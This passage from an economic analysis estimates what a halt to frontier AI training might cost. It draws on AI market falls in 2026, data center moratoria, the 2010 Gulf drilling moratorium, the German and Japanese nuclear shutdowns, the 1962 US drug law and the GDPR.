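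Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT came out, according to Furman. Many Americans own shares in these companies through retirement accounts and pension funds, so exposure to AI shares is wide.

Credit could spread the damage further. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models the boom as a contest for a few dominant positions. Companies borrow to invest early, and some own stakes in their customers or suppliers. If revenue disappoints and a borrower cannot repay, it has to sell its chips. AI hardware is specialized, so the likely buyers are other AI companies, which may be short of money at the same time. The price drops, which reduces the value of the chips other companies have pledged as collateral. Losses therefore grow with debt, and one company's failure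 can spread to others.

The paper concerns a bust that starts with weak revenue. A training halt would be a different trigger but could feed the same process, because every developer would want fewer chips on the same day. If inference took up most of the spare capacity, chip prices might hold and loans might stay sound. A halt after several more years of borrowing would be riskier, since larger booms in the model end in deeper busts. Outsiders may find it hard to judge how much borrowing there is. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) warns that the industry increasingly uses debt structures that mask the real risk.

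The effect on jobs is likely to be modest unless a credit crisis follows. Reversing the 0.3-point fall in unemployment that Furman attributes to the boom would put roughly half a million Americans out of work. Other industries could keep using current models after a halt to training. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that the effects of these models on employment and productivity have been small so far.

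Some industries would gain from a halt. The same economists find that demand from data centers has pushed up the price of memory chips, so manufacturers of phones and cars might pay less after a halt. Lower interest rates would help home builders. Furman describes an economy already at full employment with inflation above target, in which other industries could use the workers and capital that AI gave up. That was less clear by early December, when the government reported that employers had cut a net 6,000 jobs in November.

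### When canceled investment is a saving

Companies competing for a dominant position can invest more than is good for society. If two developers each spend an extra $10 billion to get ahead in the same market, their chances of winning may not change. The spending is rational for each company, since falling behind would be worse, but society has paid $20 billion for whatever improvement in the technology results.

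*The AI investment race* estimates that AI companies invest about 1.5 times the socially efficient amount, or around three times if demand for AI responds less to price. A third of the investment is excess on the lower estimate, and two-thirds on the higher one. A halt would save society money if it canceled only excess spending that companies had not yet made. Applying the lower estimate crudely to the hyperscalers' $795 billion for 2026 suggests the saving could be about $265 billion a year.

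A real halt would stop useful projects along with wasteful ones, and it could not recover money already spent on chips and buildings. A halt that bound all the competitors would suspend the race, but if it bound only one, the others would have as much reason to spend as before. The estimate of excess investment depends on how valuable AI turns out to be, because a very strong technology could justify much of the spending that now looks wasteful.

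*The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) applies a similar argument to limits on data centers. It cites the analyst Paul Kedrosky, who thinks a political backlash might save AI companies from overbuilding. If the industry can support 100 new data centers and plans 1,000, a restriction could prevent it from building 900 too many. MacCarthy and Klaus would like developers to spend less on training and more on inference, though they admit that this may not work as a business. They also claim that new models bring ever smaller improvements, which is hard to reconcile with Fable 5's clear lead over Anthropic's older models.

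### The share falls of September and November 2026

Amodei and other AI leaders publicly called for slower development in September, which provided a small test of how markets might react to a halt. On the next trading day, Monday, September 14, chip stocks lost the most. One investment manager told Reuters that suppliers' shares were falling more than hyperscalers' because suppliers depend most on continued rapid improvement in AI. The overall reaction was small, with the S&P 500 staying about 2 percent below its record. Another manager said he would worry once companies canceled orders or construction deals.

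The November fall was much larger. Democrats won the midterm elections on November 3, and voters backed data center restrictions in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The S&P 500 rose 1.6 percent the next day, but on November 5 it fell 4.4 percent and the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent, the worst day for both since April 2025 (Mollman 2026, *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*). Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lost about 9 percent. By that afternoon, US shares had lost roughly $3 trillion (Gioino 2026, *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*).

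President Trump blamed the losses on the election results, and NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) also attributed them to fear that Congress and the states would restrict AI. MacCarthy and Klaus call this a rewriting of history. They point out that AI shares had already fallen in October, after Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Earlier still, on July 23, the seven largest technology companies lost about $800 billion in market value in one day while investors were worried about AI spending.

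The best evidence for the regulatory explanation comes from Wednesday, the day before the crash. While the wider market was rising, Vistra, a power company, fell 14 percent, and Vertiv, which sells data center equipment, fell 13 percent. Some of the largest technology companies, which pay for data center construction, rose. Fear of construction limits fits this pattern better than doubts about AI's profits, which would probably have hurt those companies too. Thursday is harder to interpret because Gioino also reports heavy overnight selling in Asia, weak earnings at some chip companies and a rebound in oil prices.

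Whatever the cause, the market soon recovered most of the loss. By November 11 the S&P 500 was within 1 percent of its close before the crash, although the election results had not changed. AI shares then fell again. Between October 6 and November 20, Nvidia lost 47.5 percent and the S&P 500 lost 11.6 percent, according to Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. Much of the decline had little to do with new rules. Nvidia's board was investigating its chief executive, and Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026) mentions a critical report on the chip maker AMD by an investor betting against its shares. Capital Economics said shares would fall further, while Goldman Sachs remained optimistic, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI stocks are selling off after Anthropic's record IPO*.

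Fear of regulation probably explains a good part of the fall on November 5 but only a small part of the decline over the whole autumn. Even the November 5 fall doesn't directly show how much a pause would lower share prices, because prices respond to changes in an event's probability. If the whole 4.4 percent fall came from a 20-point rise in the chance of severe restrictions, certain restrictions would imply a fall of 22 percent, close to McCluskey's result. If the chance rose by 60 points, the implied fall would be about 7 percent. Nobody measured that change in probability, and the restrictions investors had in mind mostly concerned construction.

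Anthropic's delay in training had no obvious effect on the market. On December 1, the day after the company disclosed it, AI shares continued to recover, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) does not mention the delay. The delay was only six weeks at one company, so many investors may have seen no reason to sell its suppliers' shares. AI shares fell sharply again on December 4 after a report that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets. Nvidia was down 8.1 percent late in the day.

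### Data center moratoria

Texas may soon adopt a data center moratorium much larger than New York's of July 2026. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, campaigned on immediately halting new data center approvals until the state has protections for electricity and water. Wells Fargo estimates, in a figure cited by Mollman, that Texas has 27 percent of the data center capacity planned in the United States, measured in gigawatts. By another estimate, in MacCarthy and Klaus, 41 percent of planned capacity is in states that back a pause.

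The clearest measured effects so far are falls in suppliers' share prices, which reflect investors' expectations. Actual business has held up better. A week after the elections, CoreWeave raised its revenue forecast for the year, and its shares rose 24.7 percent in one day. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, said it remained committed to growth but did not say whether any companies were delaying projects.

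A moratorium on data center construction would raise the price of computing, while a halt to training would lower it. With fewer new data centers, computing capacity would be scarcer and the owners of existing centers could charge more. Part of that increase is a transfer from customers to owners, which may be one reason some large technology companies gained on the day after the elections. A training halt would free chips for inference, and the companies that own chips would lose as prices fell. Share prices after a moratorium are therefore a poor guide to how a training halt would affect data center owners.

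Builders would bear more of the cost of a moratorium. Furman estimates that only about 10 percent of data center construction is imported, compared with nearly 90 percent of computers, so most of the lost building work would be American. Builders could not easily replace that work in late 2026. Over the past year, spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell 13 percent after adjusting for costs, and spending on factories fell 22 percent. Lower interest rates might eventually revive some of those projects, but probably not soon enough to employ everyone who loses a data center job.

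## What did sudden shutdowns of drilling and nuclear power cost?

No government has yet stopped frontier AI training for months, so estimates of the cost are still forecasts. But governments have stopped other industries after accidents, and economists have measured some of the results. The United States halted deepwater oil drilling in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, and Germany and Japan shut down nuclear reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident. In the Gulf, job losses were much smaller than most forecasters expected. The nuclear shutdowns appear to have been much more damaging, mainly because people switched to more harmful energy sources or used less electricity.

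### What the drilling moratorium stopped

On April 20, 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded off Louisiana, killing 11 people, and its well spilled oil for 87 days. On May 28, Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar suspended most new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months. The order was narrow. According to *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), a federal inter-agency report from that September, it did not apply to the 591 deepwater wells already producing oil or to more than 4,500 wells in shallow water. Of the about 80,000 people who worked in offshore oil and gas in the Gulf, fewer than 10,000 worked on the rigs that had to stop. In AI terms, the order resembled a ban on new training runs more than an order to withdraw models.

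Companies in the middle of drilling a well had to continue to the next safe point, secure the well and leave it. On June 22 a federal court blocked the order at the request of businesses that served the rigs. Salazar issued a new order on July 12 that defined the banned drilling by the equipment involved. It was due to last until November 30, but he lifted it in mid-October.

### Forecast and measured job losses

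Most early forecasts assumed that almost every worker on the idle rigs would lose their job and that the businesses around them would then shrink. API's *New Study* (2010), a post by the oil industry's lobby group, reports that Joseph Mason, an economist at Louisiana State University, published another estimate in September. The government's estimate that month was much lower.

| Forecaster | Jobs lost on the Gulf Coast |
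|---|---|
| Louisiana Mid-Continent Oil and Gas Association | 30,000 to 46,000 |
| Dismukes, Louisiana State University | 35,000 |
| Minerals Management Service, the federal regulator | 23,000 |
| Mason, Louisiana State University | 19,536 |
| Inter-agency report | 8,000 to 12,000 |

Starting from interviews with rig companies, the agencies estimated that the number of people working on the rigs fell by about 2,000 on average, from 9,700, and that spending on drilling fell by $1.8 billion over six months. They then assumed that every $92,136 of spending supported one job for a year, which gives about 19,600 jobs. They counted only 40 to 60 percent of those jobs, because the halt was temporary and the oil spill clean-up was bringing new money into the region.

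The agencies chose the final reduction by judgment and admitted that they did not know the right amount. Without it, their result would have been almost identical to Mason's. Mason also objected that the agencies, which had promised the companies confidentiality, had not disclosed their survey methods. According to IADC's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*, Louisiana officials complained that the government had made its estimate after imposing the moratorium rather than before.

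Employment records are better evidence than any of the forecasts. From April to July 2010, employment rose by 0.7 percent in the five Louisiana parishes (counties) that support most deepwater drilling, the same as in the state as a whole. Unemployment in those parishes rose by 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.4 statewide. By mid-September, only 820 of the more than 300,000 continuing claims for unemployment insurance in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas cited the moratorium. That count excludes the self-employed, who were not eligible.

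Joseph Aldy, a Harvard economist who had advised the Obama White House on energy, later studied the same events in *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Oil Drilling Moratorium* (2014). He compared changes in employment and wages along the Gulf Coast with those in places that the spill and the moratorium did not directly affect. Louisiana's coastal parishes, especially the oil-dependent ones, gained jobs and wages relative to the comparison areas. Florida's Gulf Coast lost jobs, especially south of the Panhandle. Florida had little to lose from a drilling ban, so the spill probably caused those losses by keeping tourists away.

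### Why so few rig workers lost their jobs

Rig companies kept most of their crews, moving some to maintenance and equipment upgrades, because skilled workers would have been expensive to replace. As of September 10, 41 of the 46 deepwater rigs were still in the Gulf. But the companies told the agencies that they could not keep doing this during a longer moratorium. The small job losses are therefore evidence about a halt of roughly six months with an announced end date. AI laboratories would have a similar reason to keep their researchers through a short pause, but the Gulf moratorium provides little evidence of what they would do in a pause of several years.

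The clean-up makes the results harder to interpret. BP, the company responsible for the well, spent more than $8 billion on the spill in the first three months of the moratorium, while spending on deepwater drilling fell by about $1 billion. Not all of BP's money went to the Gulf Coast, but enough of it probably did to hide a substantial loss from drilling. Aldy's estimates combine the effects of the spill, the clean-up and the moratorium, so they cannot isolate the moratorium's effect. An AI pause would bring no comparable burst of spending unless governments or companies paid for it, for example by expanding safety research.

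Employment figures also exclude the cost of idle equipment. Most operators had to keep paying long leases on their rigs. Leasing and running a large floating rig cost about $720,000 a day, and the inter-agency report assumes that half of this was for the lease, including the crew. At that rate, an operator paid about $66 million to lease an idle rig for six months. The payment was a transfer, but the lost work of the rig and many of its crew was a real cost.

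BP also set up a $100 million fund for rig workers who lost their jobs. The Baton Rouge Area Foundation, which ran the fund, expected up to 9,000 people to apply for grants of $3,000 to $30,000. With nine days left to apply, only 356 had applied, largely because employers had kept their crews, according to Claims Journal (2010). Even at the maximum grant, those applicants would have received less than $11 million. The foundation planned a second round for workers who supported the rigs, such as supply boat crews. The original fund was aimed at the most visible victims, who turned out to need it least. Small suppliers were more exposed because they had less cash and fewer other customers. The foundation later gave $18 million from another BP-backed fund to four nonprofits for environmental and job-training programs, as NonProfit PRO reported.

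The moratorium also delayed some oil production. The agencies expected the Gulf to produce about 31,000 fewer barrels a day in the last quarter of 2010 and 82,000 fewer in 2011, or roughly 33 million barrels in all. Companies could still extract that oil later. If each barrel was worth $100 and came out a year late, the delay cost about $160 million at 5 percent interest. The agencies expected no noticeable effect on oil prices because other producers had plenty of spare capacity.

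Gulf oil production fell by 230,000 barrels a day in 2011, according to official data in API's *The State of Gulf Production* (2012), nearly three times the drop that the agencies had attributed to the moratorium. EIA's *Gulf of Mexico crude oil production, already at annual high* (2017) shows that production did not pass its 2009 record until 2016. The normal decline of older wells explains some of this, and companies were also finding new opportunities in onshore shale. Slow permits probably explain part of the rest.

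### The halt after the moratorium

Drilling did not resume when Salazar lifted the moratorium. Michael Bromwich, the head of the drilling regulator, BOEMRE, had said that the first new permits would come by the end of 2010, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *First deep-water oil drilling permit since Gulf oil spill plays it safe*. The first came on February 28, 2011, four and a half months after the moratorium ended. It went to Noble Energy for a well it had started four days before the explosion and suspended in June. Restarting the well carried an added cost, because Noble would have to drill around the plugs it had set when it stopped (BOEMRE 2011).

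Critics called the delay in approving deepwater drilling a "permitorium". Staff of the House Oversight Committee (2012) wrote, in a report hostile to the administration, that the regulator issued no new deepwater permits until a federal judge ordered it to act on five applications. *Oil and Gas Management* (2012), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency, the GAO, measured how long the regulator took to approve new deepwater wells.

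| Period | Applications approved | Median review time |
|---|---|---|
| January 2005 to April 2010 | 414 | 20 days |
| October 2010 to May 2011 | 2 | 68 days |
| June to September 2011 | 8 | 32 days |

These figures probably understate the delay. They include only applications that a company filed and the regulator approved within the same period, so they leave out the applications that waited longest. The auditors called the analysis provisional for this reason.

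Part of the delay came from safety work that the regulator had not done before. Under the new requirements, companies had to submit detailed drawings of their blowout preventers, the devices that are supposed to seal a well in an emergency. The regulator's engineers at first lacked the expertise to review the drawings. They printed out each one, hung it on a wall and traced every line. They found mistakes, and some companies took up to six months to send corrected drawings. The review mattered for safety because a misconnected hose on the Deepwater Horizon's own blowout preventer had led the operator to activate the wrong part repeatedly as the well was blowing out.

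The moratorium was meant to allow time for this kind of safety review, but much of the review happened afterward because the regulator was not ready. An AI pause could continue in the same way if developers needed approval for each large training run after it officially ended. In practice, the pause would last until the government had hired and trained people who could judge the applications.

It is unclear when drilling permits returned to normal. In January 2012 the business group Greater New Orleans Inc. said that deepwater permits were still more than 70 percent below historical levels, according to WWNO's *Business Complains Offshore Drilling Permits Still Stalled* (2012). But Dittrick (2012), in *US deepwater permits nearing issuance pace before Macondo oil spill*, counted 61 permits in the year to February 2012, compared with 67 in the same period of 2009–10. The two presumably counted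 different kinds of permit or used different years for comparison. The business group's survey of 102 companies, reported by The Daily Signal, found that firms were laying off workers and cutting hours and pay because permits were slow. Companies in trouble had more reason to respond, so the survey is weak evidence of how widespread the damage was. It is consistent, however, with the government's expectation that small businesses would suffer most.

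### Germany's nuclear shutdown

An earthquake and tsunami wrecked Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. In response, the German government immediately closed almost half of Germany's reactors and decided to close the rest by 2022. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that the phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from additional deaths due to air pollution.

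The economists trained a model on hourly power plant data to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They estimated the effect as the difference between that prediction and what actually happened. Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the nuclear electricity, and gas plants replaced some.

The published range is lower than the estimate in Jarvis and colleagues' January 2020 working paper, which put the cost at $12.2 billion a year, or about €11 billion at the time. News coverage still often repeats the older figure. World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* reports that $8.7 billion of it came from a 12 percent increase in local air pollution. The working paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), attributes 1,100 deaths a year to the phase-out. The economists revised their estimates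 before publication, so this death toll should not be combined with the published cost range.

Other details of the losses come only from the working paper. Carbon dioxide emissions rose by 36.3 million tons a year, at a cost of $1.8 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. Subtracting pollution and climate damage from the total leaves only about $1.7 billion for everything else, such as extra fuel and imported power. Most of the cost did not show up in wholesale electricity prices, which rose by only 3.9 percent, according to the American Council on Science and Health. It also reports that nuclear plants lost $2.2 billion a year in revenue to fossil fuel plants.

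In 2021 the German government agreed to pay the four utilities that owned the reactors about €2.4 billion for electricity they could no longer generate and for investments that the shutdown had made worthless. People who breathed the extra pollution received no compensation. The payment transferred money from taxpayers to shareholders and was smaller than even the low estimate of one year's social cost.

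The estimates depend heavily on the value placed on each life. The working paper's figures imply about $7.9 million per death. Many of the people air pollution kills are old or already ill, so counting lost years of life instead of deaths would probably produce a much lower total.

It is also uncertain what Germany would have done otherwise. A phase-out can encourage investment in wind and solar power, which would reduce the cost of the phase-out. In the working paper's test case with an extra 30 terawatt-hours of renewable electricity a year, pollution and climate damage fell by only about 15 percent, from $10.5 billion to $8.9 billion. A harder problem is that Germany had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002 and had extended the reactors' lives only in late 2010. The decision after Fukushima therefore changed less relative to the 2002 law than relative to a scenario in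 which the reactors kept running.

Some later estimates are higher. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) attributes 24,000 premature deaths to the phase-out, or about 1,600 a year since 2011. It also covers the reactors that closed last, which the working paper did not. WePlanet campaigns for nuclear power, so it has an interest in a high number.

Closing the reactors removed the risk of an accident, but Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate that risk, or the cost of an accident, to think the phase-out was worth it. This seems right for expected deaths, though someone who gives extra weight to rare disasters could disagree.

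### Japan's nuclear shutdown

Japan's reactors went out of service over about a year, as operators stopped them for inspections and then could not get permission to restart. Utilities burned fossil fuels instead, which made electricity more expensive. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) finds that people responded by using less energy, and that more of them died in very cold weather. This was probably because some households heated their homes less. The study covers only the effect of higher prices, so any deaths from the fossil fuel plants' pollution would be additional.

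An earlier version of the paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019), went further and estimated that higher electricity prices had killed more people than the accident itself. A 2020 research brief by the same economists for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attributes 1,232 deaths to the evacuation and cites a projection of 130 deaths from radiation. Deaths from higher prices would exceed the combined total within four years, but only if the effect in the areas they studied also applied to the rest of Japan. The abstract of the 2021 version leaves out the comparison.

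The extrapolation is a weakness, because homes, heating and the age of the population differ from place to place. The effect of prices is also hard to isolate, since the Japanese government was asking people to save electricity at the same time. But the biggest problem is comparing deaths from higher prices with deaths from the Fukushima accident, because shutting down the other reactors could only prevent future accidents. If higher prices killed as many people in four years as the accident did, the shutdown would have to prevent an accident of that size about every four years to save as many lives as it took. That is a very high rate, although a future accident could be much worse, and the calculation leaves out contaminated land and lost homes.

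The evacuation caused about 90 percent of the deaths in the accident total. Some evacuation may well have been necessary, but those deaths also resulted from acting quickly.

### Harm from substitutes

Harm from substitutes is the extra harm caused when people replace a halted activity with something else or go without. It depends on how much of the substitute people use and how much worse it is than the original. In the Gulf, oil from other places replaced the delayed oil and served roughly the same purpose. In Germany, the substitute was largely coal power, which is far deadlier than nuclear power. In Japan, many households cut back on electricity.

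The costs of idle equipment and workers were smaller. Running the Gulf's whole deepwater fleet cost about $800 million a month. If every rig, worker and supply boat had sat idle from the first order to stop drilling in May 2010 until the first permit nine months later, the loss would have been about $7 billion. The actual loss must be much lower, because operators stopped buying many supplies and some workers found other things to do. Germany's nuclear shutdown cost €3 billion to €8 billion every year, mostly because of the power that replaced nuclear.

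Only part of the German cost was a transition cost. Germany could not have built enough clean power stations in 2011 to replace almost half of its reactors at once, so the extra coal it burned that year was clearly a result of the sudden change. A decade later, the country had had time to build replacements, so the remaining pollution was closer to a lasting cost of choosing to do without nuclear power.

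A halt to AI training would leave people with the current models, so the harm from switching to substitutes should be modest, except where a newer model would have made fewer dangerous mistakes. Withdrawing existing models could do more harm. A company that lost access to a well-guarded model might switch to an open-weight model, whose safeguards users can remove, and a patient who had relied on AI to check a diagnosis might have no other way to check it.

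Substitutes can also be better than what they replace. Society might gain if a laboratory moved its idle researchers and chips to safety work. Officials would also probably notice idle chips and layoffs within weeks, whereas economists took years to estimate how many people had died because of Germany's and Japan's replacements for nuclear power.

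## What did sweeping new rules do to drug development and data-based businesses?

The drilling and nuclear orders stopped an activity outright, but governments could also let AI development continue under much stricter rules. In McCluskey's model of a two-year pause, most of the loss came from the rules that followed it. Two earlier laws tightened the rules for a whole industry. A 1962 US law made drug companies prove that new drugs work, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted the use of personal data since 2018. Economists still argue about how much of the damage these laws caused. Much of it lasted for years, so it is more a lasting cost of the new rules than a transition cost.

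### What the 1962 law changed

Starting in 1938, companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it in the United States. If the agency did not object within 60 days, they could start selling. After thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments in October 1962.

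*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) describes the main changes. Companies had to submit scientific evidence that a drug worked, in addition to evidence that it was safe. Before testing it on people, they had to give the FDA the results of animal tests and a plan for the human tests. Drugs were also no longer approved automatically if the FDA did not respond. A slow review could now keep a drug off the market without the agency rejecting it, much as slow permits later held up drilling in the Gulf.

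In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon (1977) counted the new chemical entities, meaning drugs based on a compound nobody had sold before. The second row's sales shares for new drugs come from their longer study with Thomas.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs introduced | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| New drugs' share of all prescription drug sales | 20.0% | 8.6% | 5.5% |
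| Companies that introduced at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four largest companies' share of new-drug sales | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest companies' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

### How much of the fall the law caused

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published a cost-benefit study that blamed the law for the whole decline. He estimated how the number of new drugs had followed demand between 1948 and 1962, using measures such as prescriptions and spending on doctors. He used that relationship to forecast how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the law, and attributed the entire shortfall to it. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile, he concluded that the law had halved the number of new drugs each year, doubled the cost of developing one and imposed a net cost of $300 million to $400 million a year.

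This method mistakenly attributes to the law any decline in new drugs after 1962 that had other causes. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate subcommittee that the thalidomide disaster would have made doctors and companies more cautious even if the FDA had done nothing for a few years. Safety testing was also becoming more elaborate and expensive as the science advanced.

The decline may also have started before the law. Grabowski and Vernon put introductions at more than 50 a year at the end of the 1950s, but the average for 1957–61 was only 47, so the number had probably begun to fall by 1960 or 1961. Comparisons that start from the peak therefore exaggerate the law's effect. A Cato Institute article, for example, compares 50 new drugs a year in 1955–60 with 17 a year in 1965–70.

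Other countries also saw declines. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, pointed to England, France and Germany and argued that the easier discoveries had already been made. Grabowski and Vernon tested this by comparing the United States with the United Kingdom, which had similar companies but lighter rules. If harder discoveries were the only cause, research spending per new drug should have risen about equally in both countries. It rose in both, but more in the United States, and they estimated that regulation alone had roughly doubled the cost of a new drug there. British companies also had to meet American rules to sell in the United States, so the comparison probably understates the law's effect.

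A doubling is still much less than the total increase. By one estimate, the cost of developing a new drug rose from $1.2 million in 1962 to $11.5 million in 1972. The doubling and this estimate measure cost in different ways, but together they suggest that inflation, harder science and other causes mattered at least as much as the law.

The FDA's first defense was that the missing drugs were no great loss. Peltzman checked this against the judgments of hospitals, state assistance agencies and the American Medical Association, and found that fewer than 10 percent of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after the law. At that rate, removing every ineffective drug from the 1957–61 total would account for at most 23 of the 157 drugs by which the count fell. Sales figures lead to the same conclusion. If the law had mainly kept out minor drugs, the average new drug should have won a larger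 share of the market afterward, but its share fell slightly. (Sales are an imperfect guide, since an excellent drug for a rare disease sells little.)

The law probably caused a large part of the decline in new drugs, but Peltzman was wrong to attribute the whole decline to it. If the law caused only half of the decline and its benefits were unchanged, his estimate of the net cost would shrink by more than half.

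### The GDPR and the missing apps

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and began to apply it on May 25, 2018. Organizations need a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, to use personal data. They must also keep the data secure, report breaches and respond to people who ask to have their data corrected or deleted. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

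The most dramatic estimate of the law's harm comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47 percent.

The app disappearances are weak evidence against the GDPR. *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022), a reply by University of Oxford researchers, points to Google's December 2017 announcement that it would remove outdated apps, its first large clean-up in ten years. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in March 2018, before the GDPR applied. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store saw no comparable drop.

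Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected group of apps for comparison, because developers outside Europe left at similar rates. They note that apps asking for sensitive permissions, such as access to contacts or location, were about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter. But Google was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, which could have produced the same pattern. The apps that left around this time had only about 3 percent of total usage.

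The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google's clean-up, because it was about as large in Apple's store, which the clean-up did not affect. But a maturing market could have slowed new releases in both stores, and the study cannot rule that out.

Users can lose a lot from having fewer new apps if nobody knows in advance which ones will succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that once every available app dates from after the law, users would lose 32 percent of the value they get from apps. That figure assumes that developers cannot predict success at all, so the law is as likely to prevent a future hit as a failure. If developers can predict success slightly, which fits the data on successful apps better, the estimated loss falls to 17.5 percent. Both are long-run estimates, not measures of the disruption in 2018.

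### Venture investment and the use of data

Researchers who studied investment and data storage had better comparison groups. Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU with deals in the United States and elsewhere, using records from 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, monthly deals in the EU fell 26.1 percent relative to the United States. The drop was larger in the first six months, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), but part of it lasted through the end of the data.

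Some of that gap may come from deals that moved from Europe to the United States. If an investor backed a company in Boston instead of one in Berlin, the European count would fall by one and the American count would rise by one, so the gap would widen by two deals even though the worldwide total stayed the same. A comparison with countries other than the United States gave similar results, but investors could have moved their money there too.

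Deals by foreign investors fell by 22 percent relative to the American trend, compared with 12 percent for investors from the venture's own country. Jia and colleagues suggest that local investors had a better idea of how their national authorities would enforce the law. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) also found a drop in foreign investment. Besides comparing Europe with the United States, it compared industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't, which removes any general difference between European and American investment. In the data-dependent European industries, funding rounds with American but no European investors fell by 19.2 percent.

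Established companies adjusted at a modest cost. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) used a large cloud computing provider's records to compare European and American companies in the same industries and with similar earlier usage. Relative to the American companies, the European ones stored 12.9 percent less data in the first year of the GDPR and 25.7 percent less in the second, and used 7.8 percent and then 15.4 percent less computing. The European companies' storage may still have grown, only more slowly.

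From these changes, the economists inferred that the GDPR had raised the cost of using data by 22 percent. Because data is a small part of most companies' costs, total production costs rose by only about 0.6 percent for software companies and 0.1 percent for manufacturers. The increase came to €18.1 billion a year across the industries studied. A rule that raised the price of computing by 22 percent would increase an AI laboratory's total costs much more, because computing is one of its largest expenses.

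The effect grew in the second year, which suggests that companies were adjusting to a lasting change rather than recovering from a shock. Demirer and colleagues extended their data into early 2021 and found that the decline began to level off, although the pandemic makes that period hard to interpret. The number of new drugs also did not recover in the decade after 1962. Only a few of the measured losses look temporary, such as the extra fall in venture deals in the first six months. In a survey of about 650 German app developers by Janßen and colleagues, 14 percent had temporarily withdrawn an app because of the GDPR and 6.5 percent had permanently deleted one.

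### Which companies bore the cost

Both laws burdened small and young companies more. A company must pay for much of the legal and technical work of compliance whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Demirer and colleagues found that the GDPR raised the cost of data less for companies with more employees. Venture deals fell by about 30 percent for companies up to three years old, according to INFORMS. The cloud study probably understates the burden on small and young companies, because it included only firms that were already steady customers of the provider two years before the law applied.

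In the drug industry, the number of companies that introduced a new drug in a five-year period fell from 51 to 23. The four largest companies doubled their share of new-drug sales, but not until 1967–71, and their share of all drug sales hardly changed. The law seems to have concentrated innovation in fewer companies but not overall drug sales, at least in its first decade.

Large companies could also move work abroad. According to Grabowski and Vernon, 15 large American companies did almost all of their first human tests of new compounds in the United States before 1966, but by 1974 they were testing about half of their new compounds abroad first. American law also banned the export of unapproved drugs, which gave companies a reason to build factories overseas. Small companies with no foreign operations had fewer ways to move testing or manufacturing abroad.

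The evidence on market concentration after the GDPR is narrower. Demirer and colleagues cite two studies that found the market for online advertising technology became more concentrated. Frontier AI is already concentrated in a few companies, so costly licensing might keep out new competitors more than it reduces the number of existing ones.

### Costs without benefits

Economists have measured the costs of these laws much better than their benefits. Demirer and colleagues leave out the value of privacy. Janßen and colleagues estimate it roughly, and find that the GDPR cost each app user about $29 a year, while the improvement in privacy was worth between $1 and $11.

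That comparison is less conclusive than it looks. With the 17.5 percent loss instead of the 32 percent one, the cost would be about $16. The economists also say they do not rely heavily on their dollar estimates. They count only one benefit, which is that the average app requests slightly fewer sensitive permissions, and assign no value to better security or the right to have data deleted.

The 26 percent fall in venture deals does not prove that the GDPR was a mistake, because it leaves out the law's benefits. A similar figure for AI rules would have the same limitation, since their main benefit might be preventing a disaster. A count of new drugs likewise leaves out any thalidomide-like disaster that regulation prevented. The cost estimates are more useful for choosing between two rules that offer the same protection.

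### Whether two years' notice prevented disruption

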